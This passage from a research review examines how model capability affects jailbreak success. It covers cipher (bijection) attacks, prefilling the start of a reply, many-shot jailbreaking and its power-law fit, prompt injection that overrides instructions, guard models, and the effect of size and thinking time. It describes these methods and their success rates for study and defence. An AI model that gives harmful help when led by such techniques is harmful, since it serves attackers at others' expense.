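| Claude 3 Opus | 16 letters changed to numbers | 20 | 78.1% | 27.8% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 16 letters changed to numbers | 20 | 86.3% | 20.9% |
| GPT-4o mini | 8 letters changed to other letters | 36 | 64.1% | 15.3% |
| GPT-4o | 8 letters changed to other letters | 40 | 59.1% | 28.1% |

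The Claude results show that testing with a fixed set of encodings can make a model look more robust than it is. Against the older encodings, the more capable models were safer, with attack success falling from 39.7% for Haiku to 20.9% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. But when the code was adjusted to each model, Sonnet was the easiest of the three to break.

Huang and colleagues concluded that the attack becomes stronger as models become more capable. In a smaller test, with six attempts at each of 35 requests, the attack's peak success rate within a model family was highest on the most capable model. The larger test supports their conclusion less clearly. Opus was slightly harder to break than Haiku, and GPT-4o was harder to break than GPT-4o mini, even though the attacker had more attempts on GPT-4o. On another set of 50 requests, the attack succeeded 66% of the time on GPT-4o and 88% of the time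 on GPT-4o mini.

The evidence that better models can handle harder codes is stronger. The best codes for Opus and Sonnet were more complex than the best one for Haiku, although the two GPT models had the same best setting. The researchers ran their larger searches only on the cheaper models, so they could have missed better settings for the expensive ones.

A successful attack on a capable model can also do more damage. Working in harder codes used up some of every model's ability and lowered its score on MMLU, the academic test, but a stronger model has more ability left for the answer. The attack success rate doesn't fully capture this, since it counts basic and expert harmful answers equally.

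Huang and colleagues doubt that mismatched generalisation fully explains their results. They suggest that translating, answering and checking for harm at once overloads the model and makes it worse at all three. Their data fit this explanation, but harder codes are also less like the safety training data, so mismatched generalisation predicts a similar pattern. To separate the two explanations, researchers could train a model to refuse requests in these codes and test whether its refusals still became less reliable as the codes got harder.

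### Whether safeguards must be as capable as the model

Wei and colleagues argued for "safety-capability parity", meaning that safety mechanisms should be as sophisticated as the model they protect. Otherwise attackers can use model abilities that the safeguards lack. For example, a filter that can't decode Base64 can't detect harmful content in a Base64 message. They expected the problem to grow because better models would learn to decode more encodings.

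Huang and colleagues placed guard models before and after Claude 3.5 Sonnet to check the conversation for harmful content. Without guards, bijection learning succeeded on 73.8% of requests within six attempts. They also sent 100 harmless requests in the same codes.

| Guard model | Effect on attack success | Harmless coded requests blocked |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | Down 9 percentage points | 12% |
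| Claude 3 Haiku | Down to almost zero | 96% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Down 10 percentage points | 0% |

The Sonnet guard missed most of the attacks even though it was as capable as the model it protected, and it tripled the number of model calls. The researchers gave the guards instructions but did not train them on encoded attacks, and such training might have made a large difference.

A guard doesn't always need to be as capable as the model it protects. Huang and colleagues dismissed the Haiku guard's success as excessive refusal, since it blocked nearly every encoded message. But very few customers need to write to a model in a newly invented alphabet, so a developer could reasonably block such messages without understanding them. This wouldn't work as well for Base64, which programmers use for legitimate purposes, or for rare languages.

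A weaker version of the parity argument is more convincing. When a model learns to act on a new kind of input, its developer must either extend the safeguards to that input or block it. A filter less capable than the model can sometimes do this, especially if the developer has trained it on translated and disguised requests.

### Inverse scaling on prompt injection

Better instruction-following can also make a model more vulnerable to instructions from the wrong source. The clearest early evidence came from the Inverse Scaling Prize, a public contest for tasks on which larger language models do worse. *Inverse Scaling* (McKenzie, Lyzhov et al., 2023) describes the 11 winning tasks, one of which involved prompt injection.

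The model had to repeat or capitalise sentences, with an explicit warning not to follow any instructions in them. After several ordinary examples, it was given a sentence that was itself a command, which it had to copy or capitalise without obeying.

The smallest models did badly because they couldn't do the basic task. Performance improved until training had used about 10²¹ arithmetic operations, then got worse in every series of models. Larger models were better at following instructions, including those they were supposed to ignore. Some of the worst results came from large models further trained to follow instructions or satisfy human raters.

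The score for this task was the model's loss, −ln(p), where p is the probability the model gives to the correct continuation. If p falls from 10% to 1%, the loss doubles from 2.3 to 4.6, although the model would probably give the wrong answer in either case. A rising loss can therefore mean that a model has become more confident in its mistakes without making many more of them. Most of the models had also only been pretrained, so the task provides little evidence about models trained specifically to resist injections.

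Some of the contest's other trends reversed in larger models. *Inverse scaling can become U-shaped* (2022) reports that performance on six of the 11 tasks fell and then recovered. McKenzie and colleagues found the opposite pattern for prompt injection, where performance improved and then declined.

No one appears to have published a rerun of the same task on recent models, so we don't know whether that decline later reversed. In the newer injection tests described earlier, more capable models tended to be slightly harder to break, but those tests used different attacks, and developers had often trained the models against injections. The results show that larger models aren't necessarily more vulnerable, but not that size solved the problem.

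### Writing the start of the answer

In the purest form of a competing-objectives attack, the attacker doesn't ask the model to begin by agreeing, but writes the agreement directly into the reply. This is called prefilling, and it was one of the attacks that broke DeepSeek-V4-Pro. A model chooses each fragment of text from a distribution

P(next fragment | request, reply so far)

and normally writes the whole reply itself. With prefilling, the attacker supplies the first part of "reply so far" and so skips the opening words, where shallow refusal training has most of its effect.

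Anyone who runs a downloadable model can write the opening of its response, and some hosted services also allow this. *Exposing the Systematic Vulnerability of Open-Weight Models to Prefill Attacks* (Struppek, Gleave and Pelrine, 2026) tested 23 kinds of opening on 50 downloadable models, using 179 clearly harmful requests. Each kind had five versions, so an attacker had 115 attempts per request. At least one attempt worked on nearly every request for almost all the leading models, and on 75% of requests for the most resistant, Alibaba's Qwen3-Next Thinking.

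Repeated attempts explain only part of this. Most of the leading models were fairly robust when the researchers sent the same requests 115 times without an opening, although DeepSeek-R1 eventually gave harmful help on 83% of them. An opening phrase of agreement worked on an average of 47.1% of requests across six leading models when it mentioned the request, compared with 19.6% when it was generic.

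Prefilling doesn't require the decoding skill that ciphers do. Small and large models in the same family were usually about equally vulnerable. Reasoning before answering sometimes helped. When the researchers placed the prefilled opening in the reasoning of OpenAI's GPT-OSS 120B, the model usually went on to explain why it should refuse, and it only ever answered 25% of requests. Skipping the reasoning raised this to at least 99%, but made the model much worse at maths. An opening designed for GPT-OSS worked on 92.2% of requests and reduced its maths ability much less.

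The newest example is Kimi K3.1 Pro, which the Chinese company Moonshot AI released in October 2026. Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*, reports that it scored 65.7% on a test of coding agents, compared with 66.4% for Claude Opus 5.5 and 58.2% for GPT-6 Astra. Kimi K3.1 Pro was therefore among the most capable models available, at least in coding.

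Struppek, Ceballo and Pelrine (2026) tested Kimi K3.1 Pro for FAR.AI in November and reported the results in *A few lines of text bypass Kimi K3.1 Pro's safeguards*. The model complied with 0.3% of direct requests for help with chemical, biological or cyber attacks. When the researchers started its answer for it with the same short text each time, it gave harmful help on up to 99.4% of requests. The attack worked in every area they tested.

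The low figure for direct requests shows that Moonshot had trained the model to refuse them. But that training was much less effective when the model could not choose how its answer began, and the model's size and coding ability did not make up for this.

Moonshot also removed material about cyberattacks from the training data. On the company's own test of exploiting software flaws, the released model solved 81% of tasks, compared with 90.5% for a version trained with that material. The older Kimi K3 solved 33.3%, so the new model was still far better at hacking than its predecessor.

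A company that offers a model only through its own service can prevent users from writing the start of a reply. The strong results for Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol in *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* therefore don't show how the underlying models would respond to prefilling. Moonshot can't block prefilling on copies that people run themselves. Struppek and colleagues point out in their DeepSeek test that a developer can't patch such copies either, so a published attack can keep working indefinitely.

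### Encoding attacks on the models of 2026

Familiar encodings seem to have become much less effective when attackers use them alone. In the MLCommons test, they produced unsafe replies only slightly more often than plain requests did. In the prefilling study, openings written backwards or broken up with punctuation also mostly failed.

Some disguised requests may still get through. AVID (2026), a database of AI vulnerabilities, includes a test in which Moonshot's Kimi K2 had to reconstruct harmful requests from altered text. An automatic detector rated only 3 of 60 replies safe. This is weak evidence of successful jailbreaks because the detector looks for refusal language, so it can count a confused or useless answer as unsafe. The model also dates from September 2025.

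Attackers can also combine encodings with other techniques. FAR.AI did this for its leaderboard, but the results don't show how much the encodings contributed.

It is less clear whether newly invented codes would still work on the best-protected models. The high success rates for bijection learning were measured on models released in 2024. The attack also needed long prompts, typically 25,000 to 50,000 tokens (word fragments), most of which taught the code. A developer could look for these teaching examples without decoding the request that follows. But more capable models might need fewer examples, which would make the prompts shorter and the attack harder to spot.

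## Many-shot jailbreaking and learning from the prompt

Bijection learning works because a model can pick up a new code from examples in its prompt, an ability called in-context learning. If a prompt lists a few English words with their French translations, the model will usually translate the next word without an instruction to do so. Its weights don't change, so it learns nothing permanently. In-context learning makes models much more useful, but a model can also pick up behaviour this way that its developer trained it to avoid.

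The number of examples a prompt can hold depends on the context window, the maximum amount of text the model can process at once. Anthropic's *Many-shot jailbreaking* (2024), a summary of the research described below, puts a typical window at about 4,000 tokens at the start of 2023 and at a million or more for some models a year later. In *Many-Shot In-Context Learning* (2024), Agarwal, Singh and colleagues used larger windows to give models hundreds or thousands of examples, which improved results on a wide variety of tasks. They also found that many examples, unlike a few, could override biases acquired in pretraining, so enough examples might also override safety training.

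### Hundreds of examples of a compliant assistant

Anil, Durmus and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Many-shot Jailbreaking* with prompts that contain a long invented dialogue, in which an assistant answers one harmful question after another, followed by the attacker's real question. A model without safety training wrote the examples, or "shots", and the researchers used up to 256 of them.

They tested Claude 2.0 on four kinds of harmful question. The table gives the percentage that it answered harmfully.

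| Examples in the prompt | Violence and hate | Deception | Discrimination | Illegal or regulated goods |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 0.4% | 1.2% | 0.8% | 0% |
| 32 | 3.9% | 18.4% | 8.2% | 11.7% |
| 128 | 28.9% | 51.2% | 64.5% | 39.8% |
| 205 | 39.1% | 72.7% | 67.6% | 57.4% |

A tester who stopped at eight examples would have concluded that the attack didn't work, but its success rate was still rising at the longest prompts, which had nearly 70,000 tokens.

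Anil and colleagues also tested GPT-3.5, GPT-4, Llama 2 70B and Mistral 7B. With about 128 examples, all four gave the undesirable answer almost every time. But the test used yes-or-no questions about traits such as psychopathy, so it doesn't show that the models would have given dangerous help.

The examples didn't have to match the final question if they were varied enough. Examples only about discrimination failed to get answers about deception, but a varied set that left out deception worked about as well as examples about deception itself. A long and varied enough prompt might therefore serve as a universal jailbreak. On HarmBench, 128 examples jailbroke Claude 2.0 on 31% of requests, while the best older attack in the comparison succeeded on 2%. Combining the examples with other jailbreaks, some of which exploit competing objectives, raised the success rate to about 40%.

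### The power law

As the number of examples grew, harmful answers became more likely in a regular way, which Anil and colleagues describe with the equation

−E[log P(harmful answer | n examples)] = C × n^−α + K

Here n is the number of examples, and P is the probability that the model assigns to a particular harmful answer after reading them. E is the average over many questions and prompts, and log is the natural logarithm. The left side is the negative log-likelihood, calculated the same way as the loss in the Inverse Scaling Prize, so a lower value means a more likely answer.

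On the right-hand side, C is the part of the negative log-likelihood that examples can remove, α is how quickly they remove it, and K is the part that remains no matter how many examples there are. If K is 0, the relation is a straight line on logarithmic axes. C sets the line's height, or intercept, and α sets how steeply it falls.

The paper plots its fitted curves but doesn't list the parameter values, so this example uses invented ones, with C = 5, α = 0.5 and K = 0.

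| Examples | Negative log-likelihood | Probability of the harmful answer |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.00 | 0.7% |
| 4 | 2.50 | 8% |
| 16 | 1.25 | 29% |
| 64 | 0.63 | 54% |
| 256 | 0.31 | 73% |

With these values, quadrupling the number of examples always halves the negative log-likelihood. The attacker makes only one attempt in each row, so this curve differs from the one for repeated attempts.

The toy probabilities are realistic for a one-word answer. For a long answer, the negative log-likelihood is summed over every token and can reach the hundreds, because the model could word the same harmful help in many other ways. Researchers can still use this measure to tell whether an attack is getting stronger, even while its success rate is zero.

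Claude 2.0's underlying model followed similar power laws on six harmless tests, including trivia and common-sense questions. Anil and colleagues take this as evidence that the attack relies on ordinary in-context learning. If so, developers might struggle to block it without making the model worse at learning from legitimate examples.

### Model size and the speed of learning

Larger models needed fewer examples. Anil and colleagues compared five model sizes from the Claude 2.0 family and found a higher α in the larger ones. In the toy example, the harmful answer reaches a probability of 50% after about 52 examples when α is 0.5, but after only 14 when α is 0.75. The researchers attribute the difference to larger models learning faster in context on many tasks, including many-shot jailbreaks.

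This is some of the most direct evidence that a capability can make an attack stronger, but it comes from five models by one developer, and the paper identifies them only by labels from "tiny" to "huge". An appendix also complicates the explanation. In an older family of four sizes, with up to 52 billion parameters (weights), α was the same at every size on TruthfulQA and on a test of school maths. The larger models did better with any number of examples, but they didn't learn faster. On the psychopathy questions, α was not the same at every size, so the appendix doesn't contradict the jailbreak result, but it shows that faster learning in larger models depends on the task.

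### Why safety training delayed the attack

Anil and colleagues tracked the curve through supervised fine-tuning on example replies and reinforcement learning from ratings of the model's own replies, the two parts of its assistant training. Both mainly raised C, so harmful answers became less likely when the prompt contained few or no examples, but neither reduced α.

The researchers also trained models against the attack itself, teaching them to respond harmlessly to prompts with up to ten harmful examples. When they tested these models on prompts with more examples, C had again risen and α had barely changed.

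The toy example shows why a longer prompt can undo this. In it, α stays at 0.5 and K at 0 while training raises C. The last column assumes 340 tokens per example, roughly the average in the longest prompts used on Claude 2.0.

| C | Chance of the harmful answer after one example | Examples needed for a 50% chance | Approximate prompt length |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1 in 150 | 52 | 18,000 tokens |
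| 10 | 1 in 22,000 | 208 | 71,000 tokens |
| 20 | 1 in 490 million | 833 | 280,000 tokens |

The last model would look almost perfectly safe on a test with short prompts, but an attacker could still jailbreak it with a prompt that fills less than a third of a million-token context window.

Raising C could be enough if the prompt an attacker needs no longer fits in the context window. However, an attacker can lower C again by adding another jailbreak, and the developer may later release a model with a longer window. A more lasting defence would bring α close to zero or raise K. If K were 5, the probability in the toy example could never exceed 0.7%.

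Arora, Jurafsky and colleagues (2024), in *Bayesian scaling laws for in-context learning*, offer an explanation for this limited effect of training. They treat the model as if it were estimating what kind of text it is continuing. Safety training makes "an assistant that answers harmful questions" an unlikely candidate at the start, but each example in the prompt is evidence for it. If the initial odds are one to a million and each example doubles them, they become even after about 20 examples. If more training cuts the initial odds to one to a billion, the attacker needs only about ten more examples.

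Arora and colleagues compared Llama 3.1 8B before and after its assistant training and found that the training had reduced the initial probability of harmful behaviour, but enough examples in the prompt still brought it back. Among much smaller models trained on artificial data, the larger ones needed more fine-tuning to suppress an unwanted pattern.

Their data don't prove that models work this way. Across seven models with 1 billion to 405 billion parameters, the Bayesian curve, the power law and two other formulas fitted about equally well. Formulas that fit the tested prompts similarly can give different predictions for much longer ones, so predictions for a million tokens are uncertain.

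### Defences that worked better

The most effective defence in the 2024 paper changed only the prompt. Anil and colleagues placed a warning before and after the user's text, telling Claude 2.0 that the question might be a trick and that it could refuse. With 205 harmful examples in the prompt, this cut the attack success rate from 61% to 2%. Adding 20 examples of refusals instead of the warning reduced it only to 54%.

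The researchers did not measure whether the warning made Claude refuse harmless requests more often, and they did not test attacks designed to counteract it. Anthropic reported in April 2024 that it had put some mitigations into its products and briefed other developers.

A year later, fine-tuning looked more promising. Chat models receive markers that separate the user's messages from the assistant's. A company hosting a model can remove these from the user's text, forcing an attacker to invent substitutes. In *Mitigating Many-Shot Jailbreaking*, Ackerman and Panickssery (2025) trained Llama 3.1 8B to resist attacks that used either the real markers or substitutes. Panickssery had also worked on the 2024 paper.

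Ackerman and Panickssery tested the model with up to 48 examples, using two language models as judges. When the examples showed an assistant insulting the user, the training raised the share of acceptable replies from 3–4% to 97–100%. On three sets of harmful questions, it raised the share from 54–79% to 96–99%. The training also reduced the effect of adding more examples, and on some sets extra examples no longer helped the attacker. They think it succeeded where the earlier training had failed because they included the substitute markers.

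The model still learned a number puzzle from examples just as well, and it refused fewer harmless requests than before. This weakens the argument that blocking many-shot attacks must damage in-context learning, although one puzzle is a narrow test. The judges preferred the original model's replies in long ordinary conversations.

On one set of harmful questions, adding examples still helped the attacker. Ackerman and Panickssery calculated that jailbreaks would start to work at around 256 examples, or 32,000 tokens. They treated this as four times the model's context window, but other researchers have run Llama 3.1 models on 128,000 tokens. For those questions, the training may again have only increased the number of examples an attacker needs.

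Such defences may also look stronger than they are when tested on a small model. Removing the real markers stopped the jailbreaks on three of the four sets, even without extra training. Ackerman and Panickssery attribute this partly to the model's inability to interpret the substitutes. Claude 2.0, a more capable model, learned to interpret unfamiliar markers within a few exchanges, and changing the markers barely changed α.

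### Long prompts without harmful examples

In-context learning may not fully explain many-shot jailbreaking. In *What Really Matters in Many-Shot Attacks?*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2025) tested Llama 3.1, Llama 3.2 and Qwen 2.5 models on prompts of up to 128,000 tokens. Prompt length mattered more than the content of the examples. Harmless examples often worked as well as harmful ones, and even meaningless text could weaken a model's refusals. Meta had reported training Llama 3.1 against many-shot attacks, but the model was still vulnerable.

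Most of these prompts also opened with an instruction that encouraged the model to misbehave, so the filler was not the only influence on the model. With such an instruction, the success rate typically peaked at 512 to 1,024 tokens, fell, and rose again near the maximum length, which a power law for in-context learning doesn't predict.

Both explanations could be right. Before its assistant training, Llama 3.1 8B was vulnerable to harmful examples but not to harmless ones, as expected if it was imitating the examples. After the training, it resisted harmful examples better and harmless ones worse. Meta's safety training may have taught the model to refuse when a prompt contains a run of harmful answers, without making its refusals reliable in long prompts generally.

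In tests of AI agents, *When Refusals Fail* (2025) also reports that refusal rates changed unpredictably as the context grew, with some models refusing more often. Performance on ordinary tasks had dropped sharply by the time the context reached about 100,000 tokens, even in models with windows of more than a million. So an attacker may not benefit from using the full advertised window.

Safeguard classifiers also do worse on long inputs. *LongGuard* (2026) found that the share of unsafe content classifiers detected fell by an average of about 50 percentage points as inputs grew from 250 to 32,000 tokens. Most of the loss came from harmless text diluting the unsafe content. Detection fell from 76% to 25% when harmless text filled the extra space, but was still about 67% at 32,000 tokens when the unsafe content was repeated instead. A standard many-shot attack is full of harmful examples,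 so it should be easier to detect than one harmful request buried in harmless text.

### Evidence on newer models

Newer models seem to cope better with long prompts when the harmful request is explicit. *Do Reasoning LLMs Refuse What They Infer in Long Contexts?* (2026) reports that most of the models it tested refused such requests even in long contexts. Refusals dropped sharply when the model had to piece the request together from scattered fragments, and often fell further as the context grew. As with ciphers, this attack works only on models capable enough to reconstruct the request.

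Reasoning before answering can also help models resist many-shot attacks. In *Trading Inference-Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness*, Zaremba, Nitishinskaya and colleagues (2025) used these attacks to try to make OpenAI's o1-preview and o1-mini give wrong answers to maths problems. The attacks generally succeeded less often when the models did more reasoning, although the researchers had not trained the models against them. Maths problems have one right answer, though, and results were mixed on more realistic safety tasks, where it can be unclear whether a reply gives harmful help.

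There is little direct evidence of how well many-shot jailbreaking works on the leading models of late 2026. In FAR.AI's leaderboard tests, Timm and colleagues also found no universal jailbreaks for the older Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, but these tests don't measure how success changes with the number of examples. Researchers would need to test the leading models with increasingly long prompts, up to the limit of their context windows, to find out whether developers have flattened the curve or only raised its starting point.

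## Model size and thinking time within one developer's models

The larger Claude 2.0 models needed fewer examples to pick up harmful behaviour from a prompt, but that doesn't mean larger models are easier to jailbreak overall. Comparisons within a model family, where the training is similar, are a better test of the overall effect of size.

Changing a model's thinking time is an even cleaner test, because a model that reasons for longer gets better at hard problems while its weights and safety training stay the same.

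### Families from 7 to 70 billion parameters

In *HarmBench*, Mazeika, Phan and colleagues (2024) ran 18 attack methods against 33 models and defences. To study size, they compared the results of four attack methods across six model families with between 7 and 70 billion parameters. The attack success rate barely changed with size within a family but varied a great deal between families. They concluded that training data and training methods matter far more than size.

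Their scoring rule makes this result more convincing. They counted an attack as successful if the model clearly tried to do the harmful thing, even if, for example, the code it wrote didn't work, so incompetence does little to make a small model look resistant. The exception was requests for copyrighted text, where the reply had to contain the actual text. These attacks succeeded more often on the largest models, and Mazeika and colleagues suspect that the smaller ones couldn't reproduce the text.

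The same paper has an example of training outweighing size. GCG, the attack that searches for a string of text to add to a request, succeeded 31.8% of the time on Llama 2 7B and 30.2% on Llama 2 13B. Mazeika and colleagues then trained a different 7-billion-parameter model, based on Mistral 7B, against a constantly updated pool of GCG attacks. The training took 16 hours on eight processors, and GCG succeeded against the resulting model only 5.9% of the time. The improvement was smaller for attacks unlike GCG, such as TAP.

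### A steep fall with size in 2026

*Jailbreaks Are Global or Regional?* (Pal, 2026) found that size had a strong effect in a test of 12 models with 0.5 to 671 billion parameters. Each model received 400 harmful requests in plain form, then the same requests inside published jailbreak templates. The table shows nine of the models. The last column subtracts replies that neither clearly refused nor clearly helped, a strict check in case the judge wrongly counted all of them as successes.

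| Model | Plain requests | With a template | With a template, minus unclear replies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 0.5B | 11.8% | 70.8% | 39.7% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 8.8% | 51.2% | 38.9% |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 1.8% | 12.6% | 11.2% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 16.0% | 65.6% | 40.9% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 10.6% | 53.8% | 36.4% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 3.4% | 17.4% | 15.3% |
| Phi-3.5-mini (3.8B) | 4.8% | 25.4% | 16.2% |
| Mixtral 8x7B (47B) | 6.0% | 41.0% | 35.2% |
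| DeepSeek-V3 (671B) | 1.8% | 12.0% | 11.2% |

In both the Qwen2.5 and Llama families, the largest model was by far the hardest to jailbreak, but the jailbreak templates had a similar effect at every size. Pal measures this effect as the change in the odds of a successful attack, p/(1 − p), where p is the attack success rate. For Qwen2.5 72B, the templates raised the rate from 1.8% to 12.6%, which multiplies the odds by 7.9. For Qwen2.5 7B, they multiplied the odds by 10.9. The factor was between 5.7 and 18.1 for all 12 models, and the slightly higher average for small models may be due to judging errors.

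The larger models did better mainly because they refused plain requests more reliably. The templates weakened those refusals about as much as they did in small models. This conclusion is rough because 1.8% of 400 requests is only about seven replies, and a few mistakes by the judge would change the factor considerably.

A more serious problem with the size trend is that Pal ran the models below 8 billion parameters himself, in a compressed form, but used hosting services for the larger ones. The services had their own settings and possibly their own filters. In the last column, Qwen2.5 0.5B and 7B are practically level, and nearly all of the fall comes between 7B and 72B, where the hosting changed. The same is true of the Llama models, where the generation also changed. Hosting can't be the whole explanation, because Mixtral 8x7B was also hosted and did badly. Still, as Pal says, the design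 can't separate size from the way each model was run.

Some models also did not fit the trend. Microsoft's Phi-3.5-mini was harder to jailbreak than Mixtral 8x7B, which has about twelve times as many parameters. DeepSeek-V3 is nine times the size of Qwen2.5 72B but was no harder to jailbreak.

Other studies that Pal reviews found conflicting effects of model size. In one family, a model with 1.6 billion parameters was about four times as easy to break with direct requests as a model with 12 billion. Among models distilled from DeepSeek (trained on a larger model's outputs), GCG's success rate rose from about 33% at 1.5 billion parameters to 55% at 32 billion.

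Pal suggests that his results differ from HarmBench's partly because he included much smaller models. That doesn't fit his own numbers well, since the largest fall in the Qwen2.5 family lies between 7 and 72 billion parameters, almost exactly the range that HarmBench covered. His other suggestions are more plausible. He used fixed templates, whereas several of HarmBench's attacks adapt to the target, and the method for choosing each word varied among his models. Newer families may also have had more safety training than HarmBench's, which could matter if larger models benefit more from it.

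### Size without safety training

Howe, McKenzie and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness*, tested that idea more directly, by comparing models before and after adversarial training. They mostly turned the models into classifiers, which only have to choose between two labels. This avoids arguments about whether a reply is harmful, because the label is either right or wrong. There were six tasks:

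- **Spam:** decide whether an email is spam.
- **IMDB:** decide whether a film review is positive.
- **Helpful** and **Harmless:** decide which of two conversations has the more helpful, or the more harmless, assistant.
- **PasswordMatch:** decide whether two passwords are the same.
- **WordLength:** decide which of two words is longer.

The researchers mainly used Pythia, a family of ten research models that had between 7.6 million and 11.6 billion parameters as classifiers. All ten had the same pretraining data, so comparing them nearly isolates the effect of size. The researchers also used Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters.

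Each attack added a short string to the text to make the classifier change its answer. The simplest attack tried random strings until one worked. Howe and colleagues also used GCG and BEAST, which built its string one token at a time and kept the most promising versions. They counted only examples that the model had classified correctly before the attack, so a weak model's ordinary mistakes didn't affect its score.

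Among models without safety training, larger ones were only sometimes more robust. On film reviews, GCG succeeded almost every time against the smallest Pythia model and less than 20% of the time against the largest. On spam, a Pythia model with 6.7 billion parameters was easier to fool than one with 124 million. On word length, size made no difference. For Qwen2.5, size helped somewhat on film reviews and the Harmless task but not on spam.

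The trend was much clearer in a further test on the chat versions of Qwen2.5, which already had safety training. The test used the GCG attack to try to make them answer harmful requests from StrongREJECT, a jailbreak benchmark, and each larger model was harder to break than the one before. This supports Pal's finding for the same family. GCG adapts to each model, so his result isn't only due to old templates.

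Howe and colleagues think that larger models did better here because they learn more from each example of safety training. The evidence for this is indirect, because the chat models also had a different task from the classifiers. But it would explain why size helps in some families and not others, since a larger model would benefit only if its developer had given it enough of the right training.

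### Fewer examples but more computing power

To test this, Howe and colleagues adversarially trained their classifiers. In each round, they added 200 newly attacked examples to a pool and trained the model on 1,000 examples drawn from the pool and from ordinary data. They made the attacks stronger as training went on. On several tasks, the attack success rate fell from above 90% to below 20% within five rounds.

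Larger models needed fewer rounds, and therefore fewer examples, to reach a given level of robustness. They still needed more computing power. Training a model takes roughly

6 × N × D

arithmetic operations, where N is the number of parameters and D is the number of tokens in the training data. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model ten times as large needs half as much data. Training it still takes five times as much computation. The cost of finding the attacks comes on top of this, and it also grows with the size of the model.

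Models of all sizes improved at similar rates during training. Those that started out more robust stayed ahead, but the gap between large and small models didn't widen.

Larger models had an advantage when the attack changed slightly. The researchers trained the models on attacks that placed a string at the end of the text, then tested them with the string 90% of the way through. Large models kept most of their robustness, while some small ones stopped improving. When the string came at the beginning, no model resisted the attack reliably. However, large models learned less than small ones from weak attacks. Training on random strings gave small models some protection against GCG but did little for large ones.

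### Whether attackers or defenders gain more from extra computing power

Developers can spend more on adversarial training, but attackers can also spend more on searching for attacks. Howe and colleagues compared the two by measuring the computing power an attacker needs to reach a 2% success rate. Call this A, and let D now stand for the computing power the developer spends on adversarial training. On logarithmic axes, the points for each model size lie roughly on a straight line, which means that

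A = c × Dˢ

where s is the slope of the line and c sets its height. If s is 1, the attacker's cost doubles whenever the developer doubles the training. If s is below 1, it rises by less.

All the slopes were below 1, which is why Howe and colleagues say that attackers have the advantage at every model size they tested. They don't give exact values in their main results, but suppose that s is 0.5. When the developer doubles the training compute, the compute an attacker needs for the same success rate rises by a factor of only 1.41, so an attacker who also doubles their compute succeeds more often. To double the compute the attacker needs, the developer has to quadruple the training compute.

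They think defenders might win in the long run because, as model size increased, the whole line moved up and to the left, so an attacker needed more resources to overcome a given amount of training. If c keeps growing, attacking a very large model could eventually take more resources than defending it, even with a slope below 1. Defenders would need larger models for this, because extra training at a fixed model size always helps them less than the same increase in resources helps the attacker.

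This is a long extrapolation from spam filters with at most 12 billion parameters. Part of the upward movement may also arise simply because each step of an attack involves running the model, and larger models take more compute to run. The comparison also depends on the attacker using the kind of attack that the developer trained against. The slopes were worse for the defender when the attack was new to the model, and a real attacker can choose whichever method takes the least compute. On the other hand, the developer trains the model once, while the attacker in this calculation must spend compute again on every new input, an advantage for the developer that a universal jailbreak would remove.

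### More thinking with the same weights

A reasoning model writes out intermediate steps, usually hidden from the user, before giving its final answer. Zaremba and colleagues at OpenAI had o1-preview and o1-mini do varying amounts of this reasoning.

Most of their tests had a clear right answer. In the maths problems mentioned earlier, the model had to ignore any text between two markers. The attacker controlled that text and tried to make the model answer 42, the correct answer plus one, or seven times the correct answer. The researchers plotted attack success against the model's thinking time and the attacker's resources, such as the length of a many-shot prompt or the number of tries. Attackers with more resources succeeded more often, but with resources fixed, their success rate usually fell towards zero as the model thought for longer. The pattern was similar when the model had to answer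 a question using a web page that contained planted instructions.

On some curves, attack success rose with thinking time before it fell. With very little thinking, the model couldn't multiply its answer by seven, as the attack required, so the attack failed. Slightly more thinking made the model capable enough to follow the attacker, and much more made it capable enough to stick to its original instructions.

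Zaremba and colleagues also studied ordinary jailbreaks. Forty human testers tried to get o1-preview to produce content such as extremist material or help with illegal acts. The model ran at five levels of thinking time, and the testers did not know which level they faced. They continued at each level until they had 20 successful prompts, which the researchers then tried at the other levels.

| Thinking time | Average attempts per success | Success of prompts found at other levels |
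|---|---|---|
| Level 1 (lowest) | 11.0 | 36% |
| Level 2 | 16.8 | 30% |
| Level 3 | 15.6 | 21% |
| Level 4 | 15.9 | 20% |
| Level 5 (highest) | 22.6 | 19% |

The testers needed about twice as many attempts at the highest level as at the lowest. That is a real improvement, but a modest one against an attacker with a few hours to spare. The averages are imprecise because each comes from only 20 successes. Prompts found at other levels also worked about equally well on the top three levels.

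### Where more thinking did not help OpenAI's models

Longer thinking made little difference when an automated attacker could freely reword a harmful request. The attacker usually began by removing signs of bad intent and asking for general information on the same subject. The judge often counted the answer as a successful attack, although giving it may not have broken OpenAI's rules. Zaremba and colleagues therefore attribute the result to the mismatch between the judge and the rules. They may be right, but the result also means that more thinking doesn't protect against requests that fall just inside the rules and whose answers still help an attacker.

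The researchers also found that an attacker's prompt could make the model think less, which brought back the weaknesses of a short thinking time. This worked well on o1-mini and less well on the more capable o1-preview. However, at all but the lowest setting, attacks succeeded more often in the 5% of cases where the model thought longest than in typical cases. In those cases the model seemed to be stuck in unproductive loops, which an attacker might be able to cause deliberately.

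Altered images were another weak point. A version of o1 that could process images had to identify objects in pictures whose pixels an attacker had changed. McDonald, Lei and colleagues (2025) point out in *Get RICH or Die Scaling* that the attack success rate fell only from 46% to 39% at the longest thinking time shown.

McDonald and colleagues argue that thinking helps only if the model can already make some sense of the attacked input. To test this, they used three related image models with little, moderate and extensive adversarial training. Each had to describe a picture that contained unwanted text, while an attacker changed the pixels to make the model repeat that text. They then added an instruction to ignore any text in the picture. This made the most robust model much harder to attack, had almost no effect on the middle one, and didn't protect the weakest at all.

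The researchers found a similar pattern with thinking time. Longer thinking made a reasoning model with 20 billion parameters only slightly more robust until they adversarially trained the part that processes images, after which it helped much more. In one example, the picture showed a weevil, a beetle with a long snout. The snout came up 28 times in the adversarially trained version's reasoning and four times in the original version's, which concluded that there was no snout and led to the wrong answer.

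These are image attacks, so they may not be a good guide to jailbreaks written in plain language, which models understand well. But the results suggest that thinking adds to the protection a model gets from training and can't replace it.

### Thinking time in downloadable models and competitions

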